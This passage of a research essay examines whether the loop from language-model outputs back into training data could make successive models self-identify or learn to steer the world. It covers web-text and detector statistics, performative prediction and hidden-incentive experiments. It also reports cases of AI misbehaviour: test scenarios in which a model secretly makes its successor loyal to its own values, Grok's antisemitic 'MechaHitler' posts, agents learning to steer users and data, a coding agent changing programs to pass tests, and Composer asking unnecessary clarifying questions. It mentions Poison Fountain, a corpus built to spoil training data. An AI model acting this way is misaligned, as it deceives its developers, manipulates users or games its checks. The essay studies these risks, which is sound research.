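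On their measure, a loop is necessary for agency, because a system whose outputs never affect its inputs cannot control what it observes, but a loop is not sufficient. *The Problem of Meaning* gives the example of two pendulums that influence each other until they swing in sync. The loop between them is fast and never stops, and a physicist could describe each pendulum as inferring the other's state. But neither can change its relation to the other in the way a bacterium changes its relation to its surroundings by swimming towards food. The paper calls the pendulums' behaviour "mere" active inference and reserves "adaptive" active inference for systems that select actions by their expected consequences.

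The same reasoning limits how much agency the training-data loop could give a succession of language models. To treat the succession as one agent, we would have to count one model's output as the agent's actions and a later model's training text as its observations. The agent would have some control over its observations if different output would have led to different training text. But the beliefs behind the output belonged to the earlier model, and developers repeat post-training for each new one. If two successive models seemed to share a preference, the most likely reason would be that the same company had trained both. The preference would belong to the succession only if it passed from one model to the next through the text they wrote, without developers adding it again each time.

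## How model outputs return to training data, and whether later models recognise themselves

A preference could pass from one language model to the next through text only if the second model's training data included the first model's output or the effects of that output. In 2023 Kulveit and colleagues suggested that this might happen through published text, users' conversations or continuous learning. They added that the later model would have to be similar enough to the earlier one to "self-identify" with it. Researchers have since measured how much published text comes from language models, and developers have disclosed a little about their use of conversations and continuous learning. There is less evidence on self-identification, and it comes from a handful of experiments and incidents.

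### AI-written text on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. Its sample of 5.1 million pages comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use as training data. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

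AI-written text is most common on little-known commercial sites in English. Its estimated share is 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. The share is 29.5% for .com addresses but about 6% for .edu and .gov. Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. The share is 11.6% among the few hundred top-ranked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% among the lowest-ranked 90%, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. A developer that favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI-written text than the overall figure suggests.

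These figures cover the whole archive, including pages older than ChatGPT, and the share among new pages is higher. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, but on 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, says only 10% to 15% of pages give a date in their code, so the 35% may not hold for undated pages.

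Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a higher figure from the marketing company Graphite, which looked only at articles and list-style posts in English. Language models were the main author of 48% of new articles two years after ChatGPT's release, and the share has stayed at around half since early 2025. Even if that share stays constant, the AI-written share of the whole archive would keep rising for some time. Suppose 10% of an archive is AI-written, and new pages replace a fifth of it each year. If half the new pages are AI-written, the AI-written share of the archive will be 18% after a year.

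### How detectors err

Visokay and colleagues and the Pew researchers used the same detector, Open Pangram, yet their estimates for English pages are 33% and 10%. Part of the explanation is that detectors make mistakes in both directions. If a detector wrongly flags a proportion f of human-written pages and catches a proportion t of AI-written ones, the proportion it flags overall, m, depends on the true AI-written share, π:

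m = tπ + f(1 − π), so π = (m − f) / (t − f)

The AI-text detector Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Almost no web text came from language models then, so these were mostly false positives. The detector also misses some AI text, catching about 72% of fully AI-written English text in a standard test. If it flagged 20% of a new sample, correcting for both kinds of error would put the true AI-written share at about 23%.

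Open Pangram's error rates differ a lot between kinds of page. It flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, and in tests on languages other than English it detected only 36% of AI-written text. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated separate error rates for different kinds of page and ran a second detector on everything in English. They also checked 20,100 of the pre-2022 pages with a more accurate commercial detector. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This is good evidence that Open Pangram's flags on pre-2022 pages were mistakes.

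Pew's 10% is the share of pages flagged, at a setting that flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting it with the 72% catch rate raises it only to about 13%. The true share could be 33% only if Open Pangram missed more than 70% of AI-written text at Pew's setting. That is possible if most of the text is model-edited human writing, which is harder to detect. The samples also differ, since Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of text. Together, the estimates suggest that language models have contributed to between a tenth and a third of English pages.

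### AI-assisted scientific papers

Developers value scientific papers as training data, and language models now help write most biomedical papers. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate the share at 89% for open-access papers from December 2025.

They avoided detectors and counted words that language models overuse, such as "delves". From the trend before ChatGPT, they would have expected 33% of abstracts in December 2025 to contain the word "these", but 50% did. If β is the share of abstracts that had help from a language model, then:

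0.50 = (1 − β) × 0.33 + β × (frequency of "these" in assisted abstracts)

The unknown frequency cannot be more than 1, so β must be at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%. Large sets of such words raise this minimum, because almost every assisted paper will contain at least one of them. Holzwarth and colleagues used the highest minimum they could estimate reliably.

A paper counts towards the 89% if a model helped with any part of it. For a 255-word passage, the estimate falls to 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. In computer science, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports that a detector classed 23% of ordinary papers and 43% of review papers from 2025 as AI-written. A method based on word frequencies gave 19% for ordinary papers and 28% for reviews.

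Holzwarth and colleagues note that some scientists may have picked up words typical of language models and now use them without a model's help. That would make their estimate too high, but it matters less for the training-data loop, because these scientists' writing still carries a model's influence into later training text. Kulveit and colleagues listed this among the ways model output changes the world.

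### What developers filter out

AI-written pages affect later models only if developers leave them in the training data. European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected until May 2026. It mentions filtering for quality, safety, duplicates, personal information, illegal content and sites known for copyright infringement, but not for AI-written text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl, along with pages collected until July 2026, the month of the model's release, and doesn't mention a filter for AI-written text either. For an earlier release, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said its data cleaning included "deduplication and classification", which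 could include detecting AI-written text.

Neither summary gives the proportion of AI-written text in the training data. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that grades these documents, gives both a D+ for usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*. The group found 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none.

The filters in open data pipelines are easier to inspect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes how FineWeb, a widely used pipeline, filters pages by address, language, repetition, text quality and similarity to other pages. None of these steps checks for AI authorship. The paper also reports a test of the pipeline on Poison Fountain, a collection of flawed text that opponents of AI circulate to spoil training data. FineWeb kept 13% of the Poison Fountain text but only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation from seven open-source projects. In a sample checked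 by hand, 70% of the Poison Fountain documents had defects before filtering, compared with 85% of those FineWeb kept, but the sample was too small to show that filtering had increased the share of defective documents. The filters apparently respond more to a text's form than to its accuracy, so fluent AI-written prose in the form of an ordinary web article should pass easily.

### Synthetic data and conversations

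Developers deliberately add some model output to training data. OpenAI states that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated training data for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 using synthetic data from several models, including its own unreleased ones. Kulveit and colleagues describe their first route broadly enough to include this practice, although their example is text that a model published online.

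Synthetic data returns a model's words to training without their effects on the world. If GPT-5.6 writes practice problems for its successor, nobody outside the company has to read or act on them before the successor trains on them. In terms of the action-perception loop, the output goes straight from active states to sensory states and skips the external world. Web pages can also record the effects of a model's output, such as customers' reviews of a café that somebody opened on a chatbot's advice.

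Conversations fall between these cases because they record what the model wrote and how somebody responded. OpenAI says it may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-out requests, and that this applied to GPT-6 Astra. When asked whether this included conversations with GPT-6 Astra itself, OpenAI answered "no", so the conversations must have been with other models, presumably its predecessors.

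Until Anthropic changed its policy in 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. According to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, terms that took effect on September 25 allowed such training unless users opted out. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* adds that the company may also use conversations that users send as feedback or that it flags for safety review. The policy covers consumer accounts, including coding sessions, while businesses have separate terms. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 also mentions data from employees' use of internal models. That could shorten the loop from a model's outputs back to training data, since employees can talk to a model before its release.

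Even a complete record of conversations would omit most of their effects. Someone who asks for a business plan usually doesn't return a year later to report how the business did. The quick feedback is the user's next message, in which they may say that the plan was too long.

### How tight the routes are

The third route, continuous learning, exists in a limited form in Composer, the coding model that Cursor updates from live use. The published information allows only a partial comparison of the routes on Kulveit and colleagues' three measures of tightness:

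| Route | Delay | Weights carried over | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | Three to four months from the newest crawled pages to release, for GPT-6 Astra | Apparently none for GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed; perhaps a tenth to a third of English pages contain some AI-written text |
| Synthetic data | Undisclosed | Apparently none for GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed |
| Conversations | Undisclosed | Apparently none for GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed |
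| Live updating | About five hours for Composer | Nearly all | Large, within this stage of training |

The entries on weights rest on OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model.

The published-text route also mixes the outputs of different companies' models. If AI-written pages made up 24% of a later training set, and one company's models had written a third of them, only 8% of the training set would come from that company's models, and 16% would come from its competitors' models. To this extent, the loop connects language models in general more strongly than it connects any one model to its successor.

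### Finding oneself on the monitors

Kulveit and colleagues expect a tighter loop to make models more self-aware. They illustrate this with a person trying to find themselves on a building's security cameras. The person could wave a hand, or look for someone who matches what they know about themselves, such as their hair colour. Kulveit told Filan that the second method is slower and less reliable.

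Suppose the cameras show 256 people and one in 16 has a blue coat. Knowing that you are wearing one leaves 16 candidates. Or you could toss a coin every second to decide whether to raise your hand. If everyone else is also raising their hands at random, each toss rules out about half of the remaining people. After eight tosses, on average only one other person will still match you, and a few more tosses will identify you.

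The reasoning behind the prediction is that a system that only observes has no use for a model of itself as a cause, but once its actions affect what it senses, such a model helps it predict. To recognise the effects of its own actions by matching the two, however, a system needs a record of those actions, and a new language model has no record of what its predecessor wrote. It can only use descriptions. For example, its training data may include a statement that a chatbot with a certain name, made by a certain company, tends to answer in a certain style.

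Kulveit accepts that the slow loop works like this. He told Filan that a model trained on many conversations with chatbots will more easily infer, when it is running, that it is probably a chatbot too. He also predicted that, because so much of the text concerns ChatGPT, other companies' models would tend to infer that they are ChatGPT unless further training corrects this.

In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, often introduced itself as ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, a study from the same year, found identity confusion in about a quarter of the 27 models it tested. Such mistakes confirm Kulveit's prediction about how models use descriptions, but they count against the idea that a model recognises its own lineage. A new OpenAI model that called itself ChatGPT would be right, but it might be making the same guess as DeepSeek-V3.

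### Recognising one's own writing

A more direct test is to show a model several texts and ask which one it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson et al., 2024) tested ten models and found no consistent ability to recognise their own answers. Asked to pick their own answer from a set, the models tended to choose the one they judged best, so a strong model could score well just by preferring good answers.

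Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments with a small Llama 3 model are more relevant to the loop. The chat version could reliably distinguish its own writing from human writing, but the version with only pretraining could not. They present evidence that the chat model relied on experience of its own output during post-training, which fits Kulveit's prediction. However, they tested one small model on its own text, whereas the training-data loop requires a model to recognise text produced months earlier by a model with different weights.

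### Traits that pass without recognition

A model can also acquire a predecessor's traits without recognising anything. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it write long lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

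The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose two networks start from identical weights and the first one changes slightly. If the second network is trained to imitate any of the first one's outputs, a small enough training step cannot move it away from the first network's change, and will usually move it in the same direction. The second network picks up the preference for owls because that preference was part of the change. Training a network with different starting weights on the same lists of numbers would change its weights differently, and there is no reason to expect those changes to affect which animals it prefers.

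GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, because each picked up preferences from numbers the other had generated. An OpenAI developer told the researchers that both models began from the same initial weights. Models with different product names can therefore be similar enough for the effect to occur. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, those models may also have been similar enough.

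In these experiments, a trait passes through the numbers only if the two models have similar weights, but the second model does not need to identify which model wrote the numbers. Kulveit and colleagues' phrase "self-identify" combines having similar weights with recognising the source. A developer that starts each generation from fresh weights prevents most of this transmission, even if the web is full of the previous generation's writing. The second model in the experiments was also trained entirely on the first one's output, whereas a pretraining corpus mixes text from many sources.

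### Learning how AI systems behave

A later model does not need similar weights to be influenced by text that openly describes how AI systems act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such descriptions by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about malevolent robots and similar material. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. In one version's documents, the systems chose the misaligned option, which served their own ends against people's wishes. In the other's, they chose the aligned option.

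The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values instead of its developers'. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to some of these scenarios but not to the others.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
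|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the effect of the bad examples was small and did not carry over. Much of the difference remained after Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples then made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, and Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away. Multiple-choice answers from a small model may be a poor guide to what a large agent would do.

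The experiment shows that a model can apply to itself what it has read about AI in general. None of the documents described the model being tested or anything it had done. Other language models, such as GPT-5 Mini and versions of Olmo 3, wrote the documents on request. The result therefore supports one link in Kulveit's loop, namely that later models may behave differently if deployed models change what people write about AI. It gives no evidence that the later models would perceive those changes as effects of what earlier models in their own line did.

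A driver who reads in a magazine that people brake too late on ice may drive more carefully. Feeling the car slide after pressing the pedal is different, because the driver knows what they did and when. A comparable experiment for language models would change how one model behaved in deployment, collect the resulting text and train its successor on it. To match the driver's experience, the successor would have to treat the consequences of its predecessor's behaviour differently from equally detailed reports about another company's model.

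### When Grok searched for its own name

In July 2025, one version of a chatbot encountered the effects of an earlier version's output through web search rather than training. On July 8, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The posts became a meme. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the next day, and some users who asked for its surname got the answer "Hitler". On July 15, xAI explained that the model, having no surname, had searched the web and found the meme.

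This loop took about a week and required no change to the weights. People wrote about Grok's earlier posts, and what they wrote determined what Grok 4 said about itself. In that limited sense, the later model identified with the earlier one. xAI responded by changing the model's instructions.

But Grok 4 had only matched a name, like someone who picks out a figure on the security monitors as themselves because their name is stuck on the screen. If the incident had been invented and enough people had repeated it, the search would have found much the same text and the model could have given the same answer.

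## Whether retraining rewards a model for changing the world

Text that language models have written or influenced reaches later models. Kulveit and colleagues predict that if the loop between models' outputs and later training became tighter, models would develop a drive to modify the world, "driven purely by the prediction error minimization objective". An animal can reduce its prediction error by walking into the shade. For a language model to acquire a similar tendency, its training would have to favour outputs that make later text easier to predict. Whether ordinary training does this is largely a mathematical question. A branch of machine learning theory, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, has studied a general version of it since 2020.

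### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it expects them to default. The higher payments then make a default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

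Economists have debated such forecasts for about a century. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that some forecast will still come true after publication, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. If forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, a continuous graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal line where the two are equal.

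Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning. The standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. They replaced it with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with weights θ. The quantity of interest is then the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

performative risk = L(θ, D(θ))

The weights appear twice in this expression. Changing them can lower the loss either by making the model match the data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the data, which they call steering.

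### What training on a fixed corpus leaves out

When a quantity depends on θ in two places, its derivative is the sum of two terms. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write the derivative of L(θ, D(θ)) this way:

- The fitting term is the change in loss when the model's predictions change and the data stay the same.
- The steering term is the change in loss when the data shift in response to the new weights and the predictions stay the same.

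Pretraining uses only the fitting term. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affects the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in the corpus. It doesn't calculate how the weights might affect the tokens, because the corpus is fixed.

This remains true if an earlier model wrote part of the corpus. The pages record what happened after that model's release, but not what people would have written if its weights had been different, and the steering term depends on the difference between the two. In continuous learning, the model trains on new data more often, but each update still fits the model to data that already exist.

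Treutlein and Hudson's *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* reaches a similar conclusion about an AI that only answers questions about the future but can influence events by answering. A stop gradient makes a training algorithm treat some quantity as a constant, here the AI's influence on the outcome. Training this way leads to fixed points, which are predictions that match what the AI expects to happen once it has made them.

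### A phrase that a model overuses

Suppose people use a certain phrase in 60% of the places where it would fit, and a model gives it a probability of 0.9. The deployed model uses the phrase as often as it predicts it, and its writing makes up half of the next corpus. The share of places with the phrase in that corpus is then:

share = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × prediction

Developers train the next model on this corpus, deploy it and repeat. If training works perfectly, each model's prediction equals the share in the corpus it learned from.

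| Model | Prediction | Share in the next corpus | Loss of this model on that corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.655 |
| After 1 retraining | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| After 2 | 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.658 |
| After 3 | 0.6375 | 0.619 | 0.665 |
| In the long run | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 |

Retraining brings the prediction back to the share that people use themselves. It also raises the loss from the second retraining onwards. Each model has the lowest possible loss on the corpus it learned from, but its release makes the next corpus more evenly divided and so harder to predict.

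The prediction of 0.6 is performatively stable, because retraining on the text that follows it gives 0.6 again. It is not performatively optimal, because a prediction of about 0.824 has the lowest loss on the text it brings about. That prediction leads to a share of 0.712 and a loss of 0.638. The optimal predictor exaggerates how common the phrase is, which lowers its loss by making the text more one-sided.

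The derivative shows why retraining does not find this prediction. With q for the prediction and s for the share, the two terms are:

fitting term = (q − s) / (q(1 − q))

steering term = −0.5 × ln(q / (1 − q))

The factor 0.5 is how much the share rises per unit increase in the prediction. At a prediction of 0.6, the fitting term is zero, so ordinary training stops there. The steering term is about −0.20, so a slightly higher prediction would lower the loss once the text had responded. At 0.824, the fitting term is 0.77 and the steering term is −0.77, so they cancel.

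If a model's prediction moved from 0.6 to 0.824 during training, its loss on the existing corpus would also rise immediately, from 0.673 to 0.811. The loss would fall to 0.638 only after the model was released and the text changed. Even if developers happened to release such a model, they would lose the advantage at the next retraining, because the successor would predict 0.712 and have a loss of 0.651 on the text that followed.

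Perdomo and colleagues found the same kind of gap with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is a 62.5% chance of heads, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time.

They also proved that retraining converges to a stable predictor if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and a small change to the model changes the data only a little. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. Suppose people began to avoid the phrase because it reminded them of chatbots, so that its share became 1.2 minus the prediction. A prediction of 0.9 would produce a share of 0.3. The next model would then predict 0.3, which would produce a share of 0.9, and retraining would alternate between the two forever.

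### How hard it would be to steer on purpose

A developer can check whether a predictor is stable by retraining it on the data it brought about and seeing whether it changes. Checking whether it is optimal is harder. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer would have to compare the predictor with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would have brought about.

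Izzo and colleagues designed an algorithm that does include the steering term. It compares several past deployments to estimate how the data change with the model. For a reliable estimate, it needs at least as many past deployments as the model has adjustable numbers. A language model has billions of these numbers, and its developers release perhaps a few versions a year. A developer could instead estimate the effect of a few broad features, such as how often the model uses certain phrases, but would have to set out to do this deliberately.

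A model can predict accurately even if it has influenced its data. *Performative Prediction*, the survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, compares stable predictors to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no reason to revise them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape the outcomes, yet no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes. To detect a language model's influence, researchers would need to know what people would have written without it.

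### How quickly retraining erases a model's influence

In July 2026 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved a general version of the pattern in the phrase example. For any context, let P* be the probabilities of the next token in human text, and P_t a model's probabilities after t retrainings. A fraction λ_t of the next corpus comes from that model and the rest from people. A perfectly trained model reproduces the proportions in its corpus, so:

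P_{t+1} = (1 − λ_t) P* + λ_t P_t

Subtracting P* from both sides gives P_{t+1} − P* = λ_t (P_t − P*). Applying this step repeatedly gives the result:

P_t − P* = (λ_0 × λ_1 × … × λ_{t−1}) × (P_0 − P*)

Each round therefore multiplies the gap between model and people by the synthetic share, λ. In the phrase example, λ is 0.5, so the gap halves from 0.3 to 0.15 and then to 0.075. If models wrote 90% of every corpus, 35% of the gap would remain after ten rounds, though it would still shrink towards zero. If they wrote a quarter, less than 2% would remain after three rounds.

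The gap still closes if the human share shrinks toward zero slowly, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the share shrinks faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap remains permanently. When models write everything, the gap never changes.

Developers rarely throw old data away, and keeping it slows the process considerably. Suppose the original corpus contains the phrase 90% of the time, and each round adds new human text and new model text, each half the size of that corpus. The first three predictions are then 0.825, 0.788 and 0.764, compared with 0.75, 0.675 and 0.6375 when the corpus is replaced each round. Removing nine tenths of the gap takes four rounds with replacement but about 125 with accumulation. Hardt shows that after t rounds of accumulation, the gap is roughly proportional to t raised to the power −r/(r + g), where r and g are the amounts of human and generated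 text added in each round.

Hardt concludes from this and related results that retraining generally tends towards whatever part of the data does not depend on the model, even if that part is small. He writes that if clicks on a website depended 90% on how the site ranked its items and 10% on their quality, repeated retraining would eventually settle on quality. Kulveit and Hadshar predicted nearly the opposite in April 2023, when they wrote that models' beliefs will increasingly pull the world in their direction.

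### If people change too

Hardt's theorem assumes that P* stays fixed, meaning that people write as they would have without language models. Kulveit and colleagues expect models to change the world in four ways, one of which, influencing how people think, would change P*.

Suppose that in each round of the phrase example, people also move a tenth of the way from their own usage towards the model's. After one round, people use the phrase 63% of the time and the model predicts 75%. After two rounds, people use it 64.2% of the time and the model predicts 69%. Both eventually settle at 65%. The model has permanently changed how people write, although its training didn't reward it for doing so.

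This drift does not necessarily make text more predictable. At 0.65 the loss is 0.647, lower than the 0.673 for people's original usage. But where they settle depends on where the model started, and if the first model had predicted 0.3, both would have settled at 0.55, where the loss is 0.688. Kulveit's prediction that models will pull the world towards their beliefs can therefore be correct even if his explanation, that the pull arises from minimising prediction error, is wrong.

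Hardt also assumes that a model's writing follows its probabilities exactly. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) shows why this matters with an imagined photo-tagging model. The model is trained on pictures of women in healthcare, two thirds nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. If it tags two thirds of new pictures "nurse" at random, its tags preserve the original proportion. If it always chooses the more probable tag, it tags everyone as a nurse, and later models trained on its tags learn the same mistake.

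A model that always wrote the more probable option would use the phrase every time once its prediction exceeded one half. The phrase's share of the next corpus would be 0.8 and would stay there through further retraining, with a loss of 0.50, well below the 0.638 that the best steering predictor achieved when the model's writing followed its probabilities. A model that started below one half would never write the phrase, and the share would settle at 0.3, with a loss of 0.61. In this case, text becomes more predictable because of how developers run the model, not because the model learned to steer in training.

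Taori and Hashimoto tested a language model in such a loop. Its output became more toxic and repetitive over successive rounds. The loop was much more stable with random sampling than with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Deployed chatbots often fall between the two, since post-training and common settings favour probable tokens.

### When an outer process reveals the incentive

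Even if each training run uses only the fitting term, developers also choose between models, and their choice may depend on consequences that the training algorithm left out. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner does not learn it, however much capacity and training it has.

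Their simplest test requires a learner to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error in this round and removes the other number's variance from the error in the next. If the variance is 1, for example, this lowers the total expected error over the two rounds.

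Learners with ordinary training almost never exaggerated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and slightly changes the learners' settings. With large populations, the learners often began to exaggerate. Each learner's training still ignored its effect on later data, but that effect lowered the losses of a learner that had drifted above 0.5, and the selection step favoured learners with low losses.

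In another test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. An agent that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only the immediate reward, so the agents should have defected. Again, ordinary training usually produced agents that defected, but population-based training often did not.

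The researchers also found an exception that involved no outer process. Q-learning, a common algorithm, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to count only immediate rewards. An agent that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to receive a high reward when it cooperates. The algorithm can wrongly attribute that reward to the current move.

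A simulated news recommender gave similar results. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting users' clicks, and it also made the recommender change the users' interests and the mix of users more. Recommendations in the simulation always changed users to some extent, by design. Population-based training increased this change only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%.

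As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's changes benefited whichever learner came next. This "context swapping" nearly eliminated the behaviour in the two simple tests, except in some small populations with very frequent selection. It did not work well in the recommender.

Independent replications are hard to find, and the learners were extremely simple. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent was a single adjustable number. The experiments still show that a learner can come to steer even when its training algorithm has no steering term, because a selection process around the algorithm can reward steering.

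### Whether model generations form such a process

In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selection worked because each learner changed its own surroundings, did better or worse as a result, and passed its weights to others. Language model development only partly meets these conditions.

Developers compare candidate models and reuse the methods behind the successful ones, but they usually judge candidates on benchmarks and users' reactions, not on how well each one predicts the text its own release brings about. They also compare few candidates. Choosing the best of eight gives at most three bits of information about what works, while the population-based training in the experiments could select many times in one run.

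Companies also train on the same public web, so if one company's chatbot made web pages easier to predict, its competitors would benefit too. This resembles context swapping, because a model that changes the text gains little advantage over its rivals. The swapping is incomplete, since a company's next model might be especially good at predicting text in the style of its previous one.

Conversations with users are different, because each company collects its own. Composer, the coding model that Cursor updates from live use, comes closest to the experimental conditions, because each version starts from its predecessor's weights. But Cursor scores versions on how users respond, so the process would favour behaviour that improves those scores, such as the unnecessary clarifying questions that Composer learned to ask.

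Reinforcement learning in general can reward a model for changing its surroundings without an outer process. The algorithm makes a command more probable because of what happened after the model issued it. This is a kind of steering term, but it covers only consequences that occur within an attempt and affect its score. For example, a coding agent learns to change a program so that it passes its tests, whether or not the change makes the program's output easier to predict.

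### What a widely copied explanation would show

Kulveit and Hadshar illustrate their view with a model that finds an excellent way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model has or discovers the computation that produced the explanation, training will reinforce it. They conclude that training will select the computations that made the world's text more like their own output.

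The sequence of events is plausible, and the fitting term alone can explain it. The explanation has become common, so any computation that predicts it lowers the loss. But training would reinforce the same computation if a schoolteacher had invented the explanation and equally many people had copied it, because the loss has no term that rewards the model for having caused the text.

The corpus also contains the explanation without the computation that produced it, so a later model with different weights may learn to reproduce the wording in another way. The explanation certainly spreads, but the original computation spreads with it only if it is also an easy way for the new model to predict the text. Training on text therefore selects for output that people copy. As in natural selection, patterns that spread become more common, but they may spread for reasons other than predictability.

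The jokes people pass on may not be the easiest to predict. If a chatbot told everyone the same joke, a later model could predict it with a loss of zero. If it chose at random among 1,000 equally good jokes, the loss for predicting which one came next would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. People would probably pass on more of the varied jokes, so later corpora would contain more of them.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this kind of selection. In their model, users see several outputs and keep one, and developers train the next model on what users kept. Each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. When users choose from a large number of outputs, one round gives:

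new probability of x = old probability of x × e^{r(x)} / average of e^{r}

If an explanation starts with a probability of 10% and people are 1.5 times as likely to keep it as any alternative, its probability rises to about 86% after ten rounds of retraining. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if developers train only on the outputs users kept, the average reward rises towards its maximum. Outputs with lower rewards disappear, while those tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions, so all 1,000 jokes would survive if people liked them equally. They also show that t rounds of this process are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the penalty for departing from the original model weakens as 1/t. Users' choices can therefore train a model to please them even if its developers only teach it to predict text.

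Adding such choices to the phrase example shows that they can raise or lower predictability. In the table, people's own usage remains at 60%, and the model text that people keep still makes up half of each corpus.

| What people do with the model's text | Prediction in the long run | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it regardless of the phrase | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| Are twice as likely to keep it with the phrase | 0.72 | 0.595 |
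| Are twice as likely to keep it without the phrase | 0.44 | 0.686 |

In the last row, copying makes the text harder to predict than it would have been without any model, and retraining does not prevent this. Selection would favour predictability only if people preferred to copy predictable text. In some cases they may well do so, because a clear explanation in familiar words is easier to remember and repeat.

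### When preferences follow the model

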